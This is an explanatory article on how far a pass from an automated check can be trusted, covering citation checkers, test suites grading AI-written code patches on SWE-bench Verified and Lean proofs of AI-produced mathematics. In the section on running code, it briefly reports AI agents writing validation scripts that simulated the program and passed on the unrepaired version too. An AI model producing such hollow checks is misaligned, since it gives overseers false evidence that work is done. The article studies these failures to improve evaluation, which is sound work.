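# Judging automated checks: what they cover, how often they are wrong, and how much to trust a pass

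## What an automated check can tell you

An automated check is a procedure that a computer runs on a piece of work, or on the system that produced it, and that either passes the item or flags it as faulty. A word processor's spelling checker is a familiar example. Programmers use test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. AI developers use automated graders to score the answers of language models (AI systems that generate text or code), and they run safety evaluations before releasing a model. Scientific conferences have begun to check reference lists by machine because language models sometimes invent the papers they cite. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) reports that two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, used such checks in 2026 and sent the flagged references to human reviewers.

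A pass from any of these tools means that a procedure ran on an item and flagged nothing. People often take it to mean that the item is correct. How well a pass supports that conclusion depends on which faults the procedure can detect, how often it errs on them, and how many faults of other kinds the work contains.

### Faults, flags and the four outcomes

Most checks can detect only some kinds of fault. A simple spelling checker compares every word with a dictionary, so it flags "teh" but passes "form" typed in place of "from", because both are words. Non-words and wrongly chosen words are two *error classes*, or distinguishable kinds of fault. *Error coverage* is the share of all errors in real work that belong to classes the check can detect. If 60 of the 100 typing errors in a batch of letters are non-words, the dictionary check has an error coverage of 60% on that batch, even if its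 dictionary is flawless. Error coverage depends on the work as well as the tool. On letters already corrected with a spelling checker, the same check's coverage would be close to zero, since few non-words would remain.

Comparing the result of a check with the true state of each item gives four possible outcomes:

| | The item is faulty | The item is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The check flags it** | Caught fault | False alarm |
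| **The check passes it** | Miss | Correct pass |

A *miss* is a faulty item that the check passes, and a *false alarm* is a sound item that it flags. Filling in the table requires a *reference standard*, a more trustworthy judgement of which items are faulty, such as an expert's review.

Several rates follow from these counts. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are faulty. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty items that the check flags. The *remaining error rate* is the share of passed items that are still faulty, which matters most to someone who receives only the passed items. A low remaining error rate is easy to confuse with a high detection rate. Both rates improve when the check misses fewer faulty items, but they have different denominators.

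The research literature also uses the term "false positive", with two opposite meanings. In medicine, a positive result signals disease, so a false positive is an alarm about a healthy patient. Some work on software testing follows the same convention. In *GAssert* (2021), which concerns assertions (conditions that should hold whenever a program runs correctly), a false positive is a correct program state on which the assertion fails. Researchers who use tests to grade AI-written code tend to use "positive" to mean that the tests accepted the solution. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) applies the term "false positive" to incorrect submissions that the tests mark as correct, and reports that additional tests and filtering reduced the rate in its dataset from 62% to 4%. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as "the fraction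 of incorrect solutions that pass all tests". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on the checkers used in training language models, defines a false positive as an incorrect response that earns a reward, and a false negative as a correct response that the checker rejects.

In the terms defined above, a wrongly accepted solution is a miss and a wrongly rejected one is a false alarm. Anyone comparing error rates across papers should first check which of the two each paper counts.

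### A thousand citations

Consider a report written by an AI system, with 1,000 citations. Thirty of them point to invented sources. Another 120 point to real sources that do not support the claim in question. The remaining 850 are sound, so the base rate of faulty citations is 150 in 1,000, or 15.0%. An editor runs a checker that tests only whether each cited source exists. It extracts the title and authors, searches bibliographic databases for them, and flags the citation if no record matches. The results are as follows:

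| Type of citation | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Real source that does not support the claim | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Sound | 850 | 17 | 833 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **46** | **954** |

The checker is 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a source exists. Of the 1,000 sources, 30 do not exist, and it flags 29 of them. It passes 953 of the 970 that do exist, for a total of 982 correct results. This total includes the 120 citations whose sources do not support them, because those sources exist and the checker passed them.

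The editor presumably wants to know whether the citations are sound. Judged on that question, the check produces 29 caught faults, 121 misses, 17 false alarms and 833 correct passes. It catches 29 of the 150 faulty citations, a detection rate of 19.3%. Of the 954 citations that pass, 121 are still faulty, so the error rate is 12.7%, compared with 15.0% before the check. A checker with an accuracy of 98.2% has therefore lowered the error rate by only 2.3 percentage points.

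### Coverage, accuracy and inference

Narrow coverage accounts for nearly all of this disappointing result. Only 30 of the 150 faulty citations belong to the class that the checker can detect, so its error coverage is 20%. It detects 96.7% of that class, which gives an overall detection rate of 19.3% (20% × 96.7%). Making the checker more accurate would barely help, because even an existence checker that never erred would flag only the 30 invented sources and pass the other 970 citations, of which 120, or 12.4%, would still be faulty.

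The example's numbers are made up, but real ones can be more lopsided. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited the citations that three AI agents produced while working on unsolved biomedical questions. Only about 35 of 4,863 citations (0.7%) had an identifier that led to no record. A language model then compared each real source's title and abstract with the claim, and judged that 15.9% of 4,649 real citations did not support their claims. One agent gave a figure for the efficacy of mRNA vaccines and cited an eye-disease study that never mentions a vaccine.

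These rates are provisional. The share was 10.6% with a second language model from a different developer, and a preliminary check by non-experts flagged fewer citations still. No medical experts have yet reviewed the judgements. Even at 10.6%, unsupportive sources would outnumber invented ones by about fourteen to one, and an existence check would catch less than a tenth of the faulty citations. Jeong contrasts this biomedical result with an earlier study of mathematical writing, in which almost 54% of the references were fabricated, so an existence check would be far more useful there.

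A check's coverage can also get worse without any change in its results. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored each citation in research reports by 14 language models on whether the link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether the page supported the specific claim. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims were supported. The grader was a language model instructed to count uncertain cases as unsupported, which may explain part of the gap.

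In another experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that a model could make before writing. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 17%. The share of working links stayed above 97% at every setting, so a link checker would have rated the best and worst reports about the same.

Checks also make errors within the class they cover, and better engineering does help with these. In the worked example they are mild, with one miss and 17 false alarms. Existing reference checkers often do much worse. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references verified by hand, of which 33 had problems such as wrong titles, mismatched authors or incorrect identifiers. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 problematic references, but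 also 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 of the sound references, but missed 15 of the problematic ones. The test is small, and 26 of the problematic references came from a single document, so the exact rates may not carry over to other papers. The causes that Badalova and Mayr identify are more general: software misreads references in PDF files, database records are incomplete, and no database lists everything.

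Tong and colleagues compare several tools on a larger collection of 3,356 citations, 467 of them faulty. In earlier published results that they reproduce, the commercial tool GPTZero flagged 338 of the faulty citations and 1,358 of the 2,889 valid ones. Their own system, in its best configuration, flagged 378 faulty citations and only 54 valid ones. Developers testing their own tool are not neutral judges, but a difference this large suggests that much of the error is avoidable. Small technical faults can also cause large errors. In the first pass of the biomedical audit, Jeong counted temporary refusals by overloaded servers as missing records, and so overstated the number of invented sources more than tenfold.

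None of this engineering widens the coverage. Tong and colleagues' system receives only the bibliographic entry, not the claim the source is meant to support, so it could score perfectly and still pass every real but irrelevant source.

The remaining failure is that a reader can infer too much from a pass. Suppose the editor publishes the report with a note that 954 citations have passed verification. The note is accurate if "verification" means a search for the source. A reader who concludes that the sources support the claims will be wrong about 121 of the citations, and would still be wrong about 120 if the checker were perfect. Jeong calls the existence check "false comfort" for this reason. Jeong also suggests, only as a hypothesis, that a real but irrelevant source may be more hazardous than an invented one, because a reader who follows the link does find a paper.

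People also infer "correct" from "passed" with software. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a reviewer looking at a code change by an AI agent. The tests pass, but the reviewer may not be able to tell from the record whether they exercised the relevant behaviour. Jarmak separates two properties of a check: whether it ran reliably on the intended item, and whether its result distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable work. A test suite can run reliably on the right version of a program and still have no test for the broken feature.

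In some settings, a pass is acted on without a person reading the result. For example, developers train code-writing models by rewarding solutions that pass a test suite, a method that *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) says "treats a pass as ground truth". When such a suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts the same program every time, so running the check again won't catch the error.

### What a narrow check is good for

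A check with low error coverage can still be worth running, because it may remove an entire class of error with little effort. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report in *HalluCiteChecker* that their tool checks a paper's references in seconds on a standard laptop, without an internet connection. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a link checker they wrote in 83 lines of code. It requests each web address and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy suggests that the page existed but has since disappeared. If there is no copy, it is more likely that the language model invented the address.

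Rao and colleagues then gave the link checker to three language models, which could use it to correct their own citations while answering 435 questions. The share of addresses that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the same tool guided the corrections and scored the outcome, and it could not classify 10% to 20% of the final addresses. When the researchers opened a sample of 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. The reduction is still large for such a short program. Rao and colleagues also point out that someone has to settle whether a source exists before asking whether it supports a claim.

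In the example of the 1,000 citations, the editor has to check only the 46 flagged entries to find 29 of the 30 invented sources. Of the 954 citations that pass, 953 refer to sources that exist, so the editor can be confident that a citation that passes refers to a real source. Someone still has to read the sources to find out whether they support the claims.

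## List the errors the check cannot see

Anyone who knew how the existence checker in the citation example worked could have predicted 120 of its 121 misses. Listing such predictable errors before a check goes into use takes little effort.

### Making the list

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the claim that a user will draw from a pass.
2. List the ways in which that claim could be false.
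3. Mark each of them as detectable, detectable in part, or invisible to the check.
4. Find out which of them are common and which are costly.

The list should start from what the user concludes from a pass, in the user's words. The developer of a citation checker might write "the source is in a database". The checker establishes that fairly well, so the list of errors it misses would be very short. A reader of the finished report is more likely to think "every factual statement here has a sound source behind it". If different users draw different conclusions from a pass, each conclusion needs its own list.

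You can find the ways a claim could be false by splitting it into parts and denying each in turn. The reader's claim requires that the source exists, supports the statement and is still valid, and that the citation leads to that source. It also requires that every factual statement has a citation. Missing citations are easy to overlook because a checker that works through the reference list never reaches a statement without a reference.

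In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examines program repairs by AI agents and asks which operation each requirement concerns, under what conditions it applies, and over what period. A known bug in the compression library zstd shows why the period matters. The faulty decoder requested extra memory the first time it ran but not once it had warmed up, so a test that began after the warm-up would have missed the bug.

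Where possible, the marks in step 3 should come from running a clear example of each fault through the check. If the example passes, the fault is at best detectable in part. A flag is weaker evidence because the check may still miss subtler examples, so marking a fault "detectable" also requires an argument based on how the check works.

For step 4, someone has to read a sample of real work, including work that passed, and ask what each error would do to a person who relied on that work. A rare error in a drug dose can matter more than a common error in a page number.

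Here is a finished list for the existence checker. The claim is "every factual statement in this report has a sound source behind it".

| How the claim could be false | Existence check | How common | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is invented | Detectable | About 0.7% of citations in Jeong's biomedical audit; almost 54% of references in an earlier study of mathematical writing | Moderate: a reader who looks for the source finds nothing |
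| The source is real, but the title, authors or identifier are wrong | Detectable in part, depending on how closely the record must match | Varies with the tool that wrote the reference | Usually low: the reader loses time |
| The source does not support the statement | Invisible | 10.6% to 15.9% of real citations in Jeong's audit, depending on the grader | High |
| The source supports only a weaker statement, such as a result in mice rather than people | Invisible | Unknown; partly included in the row above | High: the citation looks right on a quick reading |
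| A journal has retracted the source, or a higher court has overruled it | Invisible | Unknown | High in medicine and law |
| The source is itself mistaken | Invisible | Unknown | Depends on the statement |
| The statement needs a source and has none | Invisible: the checker has nothing to look up | Unknown | Depends on the statement |

A bigger database would help only with the errors in the first two rows. Searching retraction records would catch some retracted papers but no overruled judgments. A person or a second automated grader has to read the sources to find those that do not support the statement, and a grader needs its own error list. Each "unknown" marks an error to look for when reading the sample.

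The list covers misses only, because a false alarm wastes the editor's time but does not make the reader's claim false.

### Running the code is not checking it

A test can run the operation that a user complained about without checking what the operation did. A bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, is a small example. Django's maintenance commands print their messages through a wrapper object, which passes the text to the real output stream, usually a terminal. Output streams often send text in batches, so programs call `flush()` to make it appear at once. Riccardi reported in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work* that calling `flush()` on the wrapper had no effect. During a long database migration, users saw a heading and then nothing more until the migration finished.

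Gao gave this bug to two language models. One of them, Qwen3-Coder-30B, changed the wrapper's `write()` method to also flush the stream, but left its `flush()` method ineffective. The patch passed the official test for the bug and all the other official tests that Gao had selected in advance.

The essential part of the official test is four lines long. It replaces the real output with `stream`, which records the calls it receives.

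```python
wrapper.write("Working...")
wrapper.flush()
wrapper.write("OK")
assert stream.flush.called
```

The table shows what each line does to the stream.

| Line | With a correct repair | With the Qwen patch |
|---|---|---|
| `wrapper.write("Working...")` | No flush | Flush |
| `wrapper.flush()` | Flush | No flush |
| `wrapper.write("OK")` | No flush | Flush |
| `assert stream.flush.called` | Passes | Passes |

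The assertion requires only that a flush has happened at some point. With the Qwen patch, both flushes come from the writes, and the call to `flush()` contributes nothing. A stricter test clears the record just before that call and inspects it just afterwards:

```python
wrapper.write("Working...")
stream.flush.reset_mock()
wrapper.flush()
assert stream.flush.called
```

The second line erases the flush that the write caused. When Gao applied such a check, the Qwen patch failed, while Django's official repair and the repairs by the other model, Devstral Small 2, passed. The assertion also has to come immediately after the call. When Gao removed the `flush()` line from the original test, the correct repairs still passed, apparently because Python flushes a stream when it discards the wrapper at the end.

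Riccardi might not have noticed that the patch was wrong, because it flushes after every write and the progress messages would probably have appeared on time. But the added line introduced a second fault that is easier to notice. The patched wrapper raises an error when it writes to an output object that accepts text but has no flush method, and the original wrapper worked with such objects. An error list with rows for "`flush()` itself does nothing" and "the output has no flush method" would have shown that the official test detected neither.

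Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, does not reveal the error in such a case, because the test did run the line that the patch added, twice. Gao's example is one patch for one bug, so it shows how such a miss happens but not how often.

A quick precaution is to run a test on a version of the program that is known to be broken. Gao describes five cases in which AI agents had written validation scripts that simulated the relevant part of a program instead of running it. The scripts passed on both the unrepaired and the repaired program, so their passes were not evidence that the repairs worked. This precaution does not catch every inadequate test. The official flush test fails on the original version of Django, but the wrong repair still passed it.

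### A narrower question than the user's

Some checks work properly but cover less than the user wants to know. Legal research tools are one example. By 2024, courts had penalised lawyers for filing briefs that cited decisions invented by a chatbot. Legal publishers offered products that search real legal documents and then write an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI.

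Read literally, that promise means that each link leads to a real document, but a lawyer who sees the words "hallucination-free" may well take it as a promise about the answer. For *Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools* (first released in 2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to several tools and graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so on about a third.

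When asked what standard American courts apply to abortion regulations, Lexis+ AI answered with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The case exists and contains that test, so the answer would pass both a check for invented decisions and a check against the text of the case. But the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so a lawyer who relied on the answer would have been wrong about the law.

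The percentages describe products as they stood in 2024, and Magesh and colleagues included some deliberately difficult questions, such as ones with false premises, so the figures are no basis for estimating the error rate of a legal research tool in 2026. Searching real documents did help, as GPT-4 without a legal database did worse than all three products. The study's definition of a hallucination is still useful to anyone building a check, because it starts from what a lawyer needs. It is reasonable to check both that a link leads to a real case and that an answer states current law, but a vendor can do the first perfectly without doing the second.

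### The specification may be wrong

A check compares a piece of work with some statement of what the work should be. If that statement is wrong, a check that operates perfectly can still pass faulty work. Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025) describe such a case from their work at Oracle Labs in *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*. A Java program was supposed to convert text into a number, using one data type for decimals and another for whole numbers, but the relevant tests tried only a decimal, 4.5. A language model produced a patch and a formal specification that both treated every number as a decimal. The patch passed the tests, and comparing it with the specification would not have exposed the error they shared.

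Mathematicians face this problem even with the strictest checks available. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems with proofs that a computer can verify step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, and the proof contains no placeholders for missing steps and no extra axioms, then the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Suppose an author wants to prove something about all numbers with a certain property, but a slip in the definition means that no number has it. The formal theorem is then true only because there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a trivial proof of it.

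This became a practical concern in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an AI model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean had done the laborious work of checking these proofs, but a mathematician still had to compare each formal statement with the problem it was meant to express. The other results depended on ordinary review. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

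The best-documented mismatch comes from an earlier announcement. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that some intermediate results differ. One written lemma limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean lemma needs *m* + 5. The Lean lemma is weaker because it requires more information to reach the same kind of conclusion, so it does not establish the written one. The two versions also give different formulas for another estimate and derive them by different arguments.

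We should expect such differences because of how AI systems write Lean proofs. The system drafts a formal version of the written argument, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, even one that differs from the written argument.

Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a deliberately wrong argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The theorem is true, but the argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is incorrect because it equals −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took that proof as confirmation of the original argument would have missed its error.

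None of this shows that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters mainly to mathematicians who want to learn from the written version or reuse its lemmas, because Lean has not verified either. An error list for such a paper would have separate rows for an invalid formal step, which Lean detects, and for a wrong formal statement and a wrong written argument, which it cannot detect.

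More automation can reduce this work but is unlikely to remove it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in all cases. That result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't stop a competent reader from checking a particular statement. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that lists the definitions and lemmas a formal proof uses. This makes it easier for a reader to compare them with the written proof, but the reader still has to judge whether they match.

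### No list is complete

The list will be incomplete, because nobody can foresee every way in which a piece of work might be wrong. Using it to argue that a check is sufficient would therefore give false assurance, but a single row is enough to show that a check is insufficient. Once the editor has written "the source does not support the statement: invisible", a pass from the existence checker no longer looks like evidence of support, even if many other rows are missing. The editor also knows what to ask a human reviewer to look for.

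The most dependable way to extend the list is to draw on past incidents. Jarmak likewise advises developers of coding agents to build their classification of failures from cases they can inspect. Each fault that reaches a user after a pass should get a row, worded broadly enough to include similar faults. If a reader discovers that a cited trial has been retracted, the new row should also cover papers that a journal has corrected or placed under investigation. Each row should also preserve what the user complained about. For example, Riccardi reported that a particular call had no effect, but the test that followed recorded only whether a flush had happened, so a wrong repair could pass.

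Outside reviewers find other gaps because they do not share the developer's idea of what could go wrong. Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers, not just the links a vendor had advertised. Bastounis and colleagues compared a written proof with its Lean version, when many people would have stopped once Lean accepted it. Reviewers should examine a sample of passed items and describe any faults in their own words before they see the existing list. If every fault they find fits an existing row, the list is probably adequate for that kind of work. If they keep finding new kinds of fault, the list needs more time before anyone relies on it.

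Recording who found each fault shows whether the developer's own procedures are working. Accounts already differ for the three withdrawn mathematics manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in an argument, and reports that OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits experts with finding the error. If the audit found it, OpenAI's own review can catch errors of this kind, though only after publication, but if outsiders found it, the audit may have missed others.

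## Measure how many errors get through

An error list shows which faults a check could miss. Measuring how many it does miss takes separate work, because records from ordinary use are little help. Someone has to investigate every flag because it holds up the work, but there is little reason to reopen an item that passed.

Suppose two offices each run the same check on 1,000 invoices. In each office, the check flags 50, and an accountant reviews those 50 and finds errors in 40.

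| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and faulty | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged but sound | 10 | 10 |
| Passed but faulty | 10 | 160 |
| Passed and sound | 940 | 790 |
| **Detection rate** | **80%** | **20%** |
| **Remaining error rate** | **1.1%** | **16.8%** |

The accountants see only the first two rows, which are the same for both offices, so reviewing the flags more carefully would not show them that the check works four times better in Office A. If an update stopped the check from detecting a type of error that had caused many false alarms, a larger share of the remaining flags would be correct, and the records would improve even though the check would miss more errors.

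To fill in the other rows, someone must either know in advance which items are faulty or examine items that passed. There are three practical ways to do this.

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Sound items and a way to make realistic faults | The detection rate for the kinds of fault planted | Real faults may be harder to detect, and nobody plants a kind of fault they have not thought of |
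| Have a stricter judge review what passed | A judge more reliable than the check | The share of passed items that the judge rejects | The judge also makes mistakes, and may apply a different standard |
| Review a random sample of passed items in live use | A complete record of passed items, and reviewers' time | The remaining error rate in real work | Small samples say little about rare faults, and some faults appear only later |

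### Plant known errors

To test a citation checker this way, you could take 100 citations that an expert has confirmed and replace the source in 50 of them with a different real paper on the same subject. The share of those 50 that the checker flags is its detection rate for sources that don't support the claim, and the share of the 50 unchanged citations that it flags is its false alarm rate. Each row of the error list needs its own batch and its own detection rate, because an average over all the batches would depend on how many errors of each kind you planted.

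Programmers have automated this method as *mutation testing*, which Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) describe in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as an altered constant, a reversed condition or a deleted call to another part of the program. It then runs the test suite on every altered copy, or *mutant*. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The share of mutants killed, or *mutation score*, estimates the suite's detection rate.

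Some mutants, called *equivalent* mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. For example, if a loop adds one to a counter, starting from zero, and stops when the counter equals 10, a mutant that stops when the counter is 10 or more does the same thing. Equivalent mutants should not count as misses, but no program can recognise all of them, and inspecting every surviving mutant by hand is slow. Inozemtseva and Holmes used a common shortcut and assumed that any mutant the developers' full test suite missed was equivalent. In the five programs they studied, this assumption removed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants.

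The shortcut was reasonable for comparing parts of a test suite with the whole, but it can't measure what the whole suite misses, because it gives the full suite a perfect score by definition.

Real bugs are often subtler than a reversed condition. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write mutants that resemble plausible mistakes. One affects how the astronomy library Astropy reads QDP data files, which mark a missing value with "NO" in any mixture of capital and small letters. The mutant recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed all the existing tests because they covered only the first two spellings.

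Language models can also fail to plant the errors they describe. Another mutant came with a description of its fault, but it differed from the correct program only by a missing comment. Yu and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on whether each mutant really behaved differently. The vote matched a human's judgement on 98 of 100 randomly sampled mutants.

A program's history is a source of realistic faults, because it contains bugs that developers actually introduced. You can put an old bug back and see whether the tests catch it, after removing any test that the developers wrote in response to that bug. This still makes the tests look somewhat better than they are, because the history contains only bugs that somebody found.

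Planting faults does not reveal the remaining error rate, even if the faults are realistic, because that rate also depends on how many bugs the programmers make. A suite that kills 90% of mutants still lets many bugs through if the programmers make many.

### Have a stricter judge review what passed

Researchers who study automatic program repair call a patch (a set of changes to a program) "plausible" if it passes the tests, and "correct" only after someone has compared it with the developers' own repair or with the intended behaviour. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) explains why few people make this comparison for the benchmarks that now rank AI coding agents. These benchmarks contain hundreds of tasks, and a patch that adds a feature can involve about 180 lines of edits. Close reviews therefore tend to be one-off studies.

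Two such studies from 2026 examine the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI agent receives the project's code and a real issue, such as a bug report, and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs tests that the project's developers wrote and counts the issue as resolved if the patch passes them.

#### What the maintainers rejected

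METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the patches that pass are good enough to use. In its March 2026 study, four maintainers (people who decide which changes enter an open-source project) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

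Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automated grader. METR used the 31 that had failed to look for tests that reject correct solutions, and found such a test for only one of the 27 issues involved. The figure is rough because METR did not choose these patches at random, but METR relies on it in the main analysis, where it assumes that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the grader.

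Maintainers don't always agree about which patches are acceptable. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. Some of the AI patches they rejected would presumably have satisfied another maintainer, or the same one on another day. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

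The grader's pass rate was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, or 24.2 points higher after this adjustment. These gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' patches, while the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. So the maintainers rejected roughly 60% of the patches that had passed the tests, or about 41% after adjustment. METR summarizes this share as "roughly half".

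The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one or two maintainers reviewed the code for each project, so these differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the code.

Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that the maintainers rejected, but it assumes that they never accepted a bad one. A more general formula allows for both mistakes. Let *a* be the share of passed items that the judge accepts, *s* the share of sound items that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of faulty items that the judge accepts. The share of passed items that are really sound is then

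(*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With *a* = 0.40 and *s* = 0.68, the result is 59% if the judge accepts no faulty items and 52% if it accepts one in ten. METR's human patches can be used to estimate *s* but not *f*. Anyone repeating the method should also give the reviewers some patches known to be wrong, to estimate *f*.

#### Wrong behaviour and poor style

The maintainers could give three main reasons for requesting changes: the patch failed to resolve the issue or contained a bug, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests in SWE-bench Verified are meant to establish that a patch resolves the issue and leaves the rest of the program working. If a check is meant to establish only this, it is correct to pass a clumsy patch that works, and only the first two reasons show that it missed an error.

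METR's 24-point gap includes all three, so it overstates how often the tests accept incorrect programs. It is a better measure of how often a passing patch is ready to use. A company that wants to merge AI-written code without review should care about the larger number, because badly organised code makes later work harder.

The reasons for rejection also change from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches that did not work properly. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. METR could see these differences only because the maintainers recorded their reasons as well as "accept" or "reject".

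Fussiness about details does not seem to explain the whole gap. METR repeated its analysis with a lower standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their scores from the automated grader.

METR notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. It does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated tests and style checks they would normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human patches.

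The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the rates may not hold for later models. METR found that the grader's scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers', but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when it included only models that had been the best available at their release. METR regards this as weak evidence that the gap is widening.

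#### A stricter set of tests

Yu and colleagues used stronger tests as the stricter judge. This limits the question to how the program behaves, and it makes it possible to judge thousands of patches. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, their system works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the human patch and the tests that came with it, and writes further tests that include unusual cases.
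2. The model looks for new tests that demand some incidental detail of the human patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program works out which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
4. GPT-5 writes mutants of the human patch that pass the original tests. If a faulty mutant also passes the new tests, the model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

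The whole process cost about $1,250 for the 500 tasks.

In one task, the original tests missed an error in 25 AI patches. Django starts PostgreSQL's command-line program and passes it the database password through an environment variable, which has to be text. The human patch converts the password to text first. The AI patches don't, so they fail if the password in the settings is a number. They passed the original test because its password, "secret", is already text.

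Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that the 30 highest-ranked agents had written and that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to repairs that missed some cases. Most of the others mishandled data types or boundary values. These are faults in behaviour, so they count as misses even for a check that doesn't cover style.

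The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and all 30 agents changed rank. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code dropped from first place to fifth, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved into first place, although its score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. Sonar Foundation Agent rose from eighth to second.

These changes look larger than they are, because only 8.4 points separated the first agent from the thirtieth under the original tests. Yu and colleagues also rescored a second leaderboard of 29 models that work through a simple command line, where original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%. The same kind of correction moved none of these models by more than three places, and the leader stayed the same. So the errors that the original tests missed matter a great deal for choosing between agents with similar scores and for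 judging how many issues an agent really resolves, but much less for telling strong models from weak ones.

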